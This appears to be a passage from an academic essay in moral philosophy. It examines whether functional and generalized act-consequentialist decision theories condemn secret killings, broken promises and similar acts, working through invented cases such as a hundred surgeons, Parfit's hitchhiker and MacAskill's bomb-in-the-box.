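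None of this requires people to aim at the greatest total good. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a 2025 review, groups the question "What if everybody did that?" with other ways of working out what people would agree to if they could negotiate. Someone who refuses the new hook may think the other 19 would never agree to let her be the only one who uses it. That would be a reason to refuse even if she had no linked agents and using the hook would do more good than harm.

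## Which bad acts remain after the decision theory is changed

Nearly all the examples in *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* are acts that, like using the fishing hook, do harm only when many people do them. Greene and Levinstein hardly discuss murder. But the best-known objections to act utilitarianism concern the surgeon who kills her patient and the sheriff who frames an innocent man, and neither is free riding.

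### A hundred surgeons

In an invented example, a hundred surgeons in different hospitals can each secretly kill one healthy patient to save five others. Each killing saves a net four lives. Nobody notices a few unexplained deaths. But if all hundred surgeons kill, the public works out what is happening and stops going to hospital, and 1,000 people die of treatable illnesses.

An ordinary act utilitarian who expects the other surgeons to refuse sees a gain of four lives, so she should kill. If all hundred are linked agents, a generalized act consequentialist calculates:

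(100 × 4) − 1,000 = −600

She should therefore refuse, for the same reason that she should leave the pebbles on a crowded beach. But if no other surgeon reasons as she does, the total is +4 and she should kill. If the public would never notice, however many patients died, the total is 100 × 4, or +400, and all hundred should kill.

Adding more linked surgeons would not change that last verdict, because when the effects of the killings simply add up, *n* surgeons save 4*n* lives, which is more than zero for any *n*. Lyons used the same arithmetic against utilitarian generalization. Changing the decision theory in this way can make an act wrong only if many such acts together do some harm that they don't do separately, such as emptying the hospitals. Free riding and shared thresholds fit that description, but the murdered patient's complaint doesn't, because he loses his life whether or not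 anyone else is killed.

Even where there is a threshold, the theory limits the number of murders but doesn't forbid them all. Greene and Levinstein let Umberto have children if he wants them more strongly than two-thirds of his linked agents do. By the same reasoning, the surgeons should kill in the 99 most promising cases and spare the last patient, for a gain of 396 lives. If they can't tell which case is least promising, each could decide at random, as Smart suggested for a similar problem. If each kills with probability *p*, the expected gain is 400*p* − 1,000*p*¹⁰⁰, which peaks at about 375 lives when *p* is about 0.95.

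The new decision theory can also require a killing that an ordinary act utilitarian would condemn. Suppose a hundred researchers could each kill one patient to obtain data. One set of data is useless, but a hundred sets would lead to a treatment that saves 1,000 people. An ordinary act utilitarian who expects the other researchers to refuse would count one death and no lives saved, so she would refuse too. Under the new theory, if her choice is linked to all of theirs, she counts 100 deaths against 1,000 lives saved, a net gain of 900, and ought to kill.

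McCloskey's sheriff is harder to condemn under this theory than the surgeons, because few officials are ever able to stop a riot by framing someone. There are therefore likely to be fewer agents whose decisions are linked to his, which weakens the theory's case against the framing. The theory also still supports leaving Jones in the transmitter room, because the viewers' small disappointments are added together and outweigh his suffering.

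### Promises and predictions

Functional decision theory does better with promises, because it also takes into account any predictions that others make by working through a person's reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses the case of Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. A selfish causal theorist would have no reason to pay once he was safe, so a driver who is good at predicting people leaves him behind. A functional theorist would pay, so the driver rescues him.

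The customer who owes a carpenter for a wheelchair ramp is in a similar position. For an ordinary act utilitarian, the total is 110 if he pays her and 111 if he gives the fee to charity. But suppose the carpenter took the job because she had worked out how he would decide. A functional theorist then reasons that if he were going to give the fee away, she would not have built the ramp, and the total would have been 41. He should pay if there was more than a one in 70 chance that she would have foreseen a decision not to. Harsanyi thought that only a rule utilitarian could count this kind of noncausal effect. Greene and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that their theory resembles acceptance-based rule consequentialism here, because a different decision can imply that others would have predicted something different.

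This works only if the carpenter based her prediction on the customer's reasoning. William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that we can often predict what people will do in other ways, for example by whether they are Scottish or English. If the carpenter trusted her customer because most people in the town pay their bills, her prediction doesn't depend on his reasoning. The customer is again comparing 110 with 111, and should give the money to charity.

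The surgeon's patient came in for tests because he thought she was an ordinary doctor. If he could have followed her reasoning, he would have stayed away and been safe. The functional theorist, like the act utilitarian, has least reason to spare people who don't suspect what she believes.

### How finely to describe a decision

A decision procedure takes a description of the decision as its input, including the person's beliefs and values, and linked agents give the same answer to the same input. The verdict can therefore depend on how much detail the description contains. For the hundred surgeons, it might be:

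- "I can secretly kill one patient to save five." This fits all 100 surgeons, and the total is −600.
- "I can do so, and the corridor camera is broken." This fits 20 of them, and the total is +80.
- "I can do so, the camera is broken, and the patient has no relatives." This fits one surgeon, and the total is +4.

A surgeon who uses the last description concludes that she should kill. But every surgeon can find some detail that makes her case unique. If they all reason this way, all hundred patients die and the public stops going to hospital.

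Rule utilitarians face much the same difficulty with exceptions to "Do not steal", and they limit the exceptions by counting the time and effort needed to teach them. Greene and Levinstein can't give this answer because they don't count that time and effort.

A more complicated version of functional decision theory compares whole functions from possible inputs to acts. A surgeon who uses this version can't justify killing by adding details that make her case unique, because she has to consider what happens if every surgeon does so. The function "Kill whenever your case is unique" loses 600 lives, so she rejects it. But she must also consider "Kill only if the corridor camera is broken", which saves 80 lives, while never killing saves none. She can keep adding exceptions until one more would alarm the public.

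She should also allow for mistakes, since linked surgeons may wrongly believe a camera is broken. In real hospitals, the risk of such mistakes might rule out every exception. But an ordinary act utilitarian can make the same point about her own mistakes, and the point no longer helps once we stipulate that everyone in the example judges correctly.

### Who counts as linked

Hooker has to say how many people accept a code, and Greene and Levinstein have to say how many people are linked, which can matter just as much. With 99 linked surgeons, killing saves 396 lives and is a duty, but if there is one more like-minded surgeon, even in a distant city, killing leads to the loss of 600 lives and the surgeons have a duty to refuse.

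Setting *sim* partly by the verdicts one wants may be acceptable, since Hooker also defends his theory by its fit with our moral convictions. If one setting fit our convictions about votes, boycotts and beaches, we could test it by checking whether its verdicts on new cases were plausible.

But Greene and Levinstein don't propose a single setting for *sim*. At least where a threshold is involved, a theorist who can choose a different group for each case can always avoid a verdict she dislikes, so she learns nothing from the theory about which acts are wrong. Until someone proposes a fixed setting, *sim* is at least as arbitrary as Hooker's 90 per cent.

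No setting of the decision theory rules out murdering a patient whose death nobody will ever discover. Greene and Levinstein accept that Jimmy may buy his cola when a boycott is hopeless, and they would have to accept this murder too, as Smart reluctantly accepted the sheriff's.

### Whether the theory gives definite answers

Functional theorists treat a decision procedure as being like a mathematical function. If the surgeon's procedure returns "refuse", supposing that it returns "kill" is like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that nobody has a good account of what would follow from such an impossibility. In mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition would imply both that the hospitals were empty and that they were full.

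Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, also asks whether changing the procedure's answer in one case would change its answers in others. If it approved of killing a patient for his organs, it might also approve of killing one for his money, and the surgeon has to know whether it would before she can calculate the total.

Greene and Levinstein reply that causal decision theory has unsolved technical problems too, and that the hypothetical choices it considers involve small miracles that break the laws of nature. Schwarz denies that a causal theorist has to imagine anything logically impossible. When she asks what would happen if she killed, she can also imagine that her decision procedure told her to kill. He suggests that functional theorists could instead suppose something possible, such as being the kind of person who would kill in this situation.

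That would make the question clearer, but the surgeon would still need to know what the other 99 would do if she were that kind of person. She could infer this from how closely their choices match hers. But *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a blog post, argues that a theory based on such correlations would repeat the mistakes of evidential decision theory, such as recommending that people stay at home to avoid bad news about the economy. To avoid them, a functional theorist needs a measure of how similar two people's reasoning is that isn't just how often they agree. The post expresses doubt that such a measure exists.

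MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two things run the same procedure. He imagines two calculators that are identical except that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. They do the same sum if the minus sign means "positive" in the country where the second was made, but different sums if it means "negative", and nothing inside the machines determines which it means.

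This seems less worrying for surgeons, who can tell one another what they mean. The harder problem for a moral theory is that linking people's choices only through shared reasoning can leave out people whose behaviour matters just as much. Suppose that 99 other surgeons always choose as she does. If they do so because they reason alike, a functional theorist counts the effects of all 100 choices, a net loss of 600 lives. But if they were all born with a gene that makes them either ruthless or squeamish, the theorist treats the other surgeons' choices as fixed and counts only the four lives that she would save herself, even though the same people would live and die in both cases.

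In a comment on MacAskill's post, the researcher Abram Demski replies that functional decision theory was meant as an umbrella term for several related theories, so some of its vagueness was deliberate. He adds that other theories have similar problems once they apply to agents that can prove things about their own behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a research programme, but it helps less if the theory is used as a criterion of rightness, because whether the killing is wrong depends on details the theory still lacks.

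### The bomb in the box

MacAskill also describes a case in which the theory's answer is clear but terrible. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her choice and put the bomb there only because the simulation showed her taking the right-hand box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

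Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box. If the person's decision procedure produced "left", the simulation would almost certainly have produced "left" too, and there would have been no bomb. MacAskill objects that she can see the bomb. He argues that someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to should choose the one with the best outcome.

Demski replies that we should judge her policy by the probabilities that held before she saw what was in the box. Someone who would take the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb almost never sees one, so she almost always saves $100. Even if her life is worth a trillion dollars, the policy's expected cost is only a trillionth of a dollar. That is a good reason to want to be such a person, but a much less convincing reason to take the box once the bomb is in it.

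The case is worse for a moral theory. Suppose the bomb would kill 500 villagers instead of the person choosing. An ordinary act utilitarian pays the $100. A generalized act consequentialist who reasons as functional theorists do takes the left-hand box and kills all 500. Smart's charge of rule worship seems to fit her better than it fits Hooker, whose code requires people to break other rules to prevent disasters. She could avoid this result by setting *sim* so that the simulation doesn't count as linked, but a simulation of her own reasoning is about as clear a link as there could be. Saying that the case will never happen doesn't help either, since the same is true of the perfectly secret murder.

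Schwarz thinks we can get the benefits of cooperation by changing what people care about, without changing the decision theory. If each of two twins cares about the other as much as about herself, they will cooperate even if they follow causal decision theory. But this doesn't help act utilitarians, who already care about everyone equally.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly by arguing that people who use it do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people are compared, and when. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay $1 to avoid ruin do better than those who refuse. Over a lifetime, people known to refuse may do better, because fewer people try to blackmail them. Similarly, a utilitarian can ask which act does the most good now, or which way of deciding would do the most good over time.

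Greene and Levinstein name three philosophers who had already tried to build the second question into a theory of rational choice. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person keeps an agreement that benefits everyone in it, provided the others will keep it too, even when she could gain by breaking it. Sugden explains that Gauthier applied this "constrained maximization" only where ordinary reasoning leaves people worse off than they need be, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Edward McClennen (1990) defended "resolute" choosers, who adopt the best plan and carry it out even if they later see a gain in abandoning it. Christopher Meacham (2010) proposed that people should act in the way they would originally have wanted to commit themselves to.

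Eggleston explains that Gauthier and McClennen hoped to derive morality from rationality. A utilitarian can adapt this idea to aim at everyone's well-being. For example, a surgeon might resolve, on qualifying, never to kill a patient. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that it can be rational to keep such a resolution against one's present preference, either because reconsidering is a mistake or because the resolution came from a good way of deciding. If these arguments succeed, her refusal to kill is rational even when killing would do more good. Under Hare's two-level theory, her refusal would be wrong, even though it came from a good habit.

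The doctor who plans never to kill a patient might have made a better plan. If she could reliably recognize cases in which nobody would ever find out, a plan to kill only in those cases would save more lives than a plan never to kill. So the best plan protects the patient only if the doctor is likely to make mistakes or other people are likely to discover her plan.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), a post on the online forum where functional decision theory is most popular, suggests committing oneself once and for all to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. This avoids the claim that a present choice can affect a prediction made long ago. But the post describes the commitment as a way to "force our future selves to be irrational", so the proposal is no longer a theory of which acts are rational.

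MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately, so it may be right to defect against one's twin and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Act utilitarians who are global consequentialists say the same about the surgeon. He also mentions judging acts by the rules that would do the most good if everyone followed them, which amounts to rule consequentialism. Another post, *coherent care*, describes a similar view of updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory that evaluates whole policies. On this view, the updateless theorist and the causal theorist don't really disagree, because one asks which policy is best and the other asks which act is best. They do disagree if the updateless theorist adds that an act is right because it belongs to the best policy, and Smart's charge of rule worship then applies to her too.

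An updateless agent can look much like someone who follows moral rules. She judges each policy by the probabilities she had before learning about her present situation, then keeps to the best one. She may therefore pay the driver who rescued her from the desert, even though nobody can make her. But her policy doesn't have to be simple enough to teach to children, so it can include an exception for every killing that nobody will discover.

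Judging from an earlier state of ignorance can even count in favour of the killing, as it did for the three people in suitcases. If six people arrive at a hospital, and each is equally likely to be the healthy one whose organs could save the other five, then before the tests all six have reason to want the surgeon to commit to killing whoever is healthy. If she does what they would have wanted then, she kills that person as soon as the results come back.
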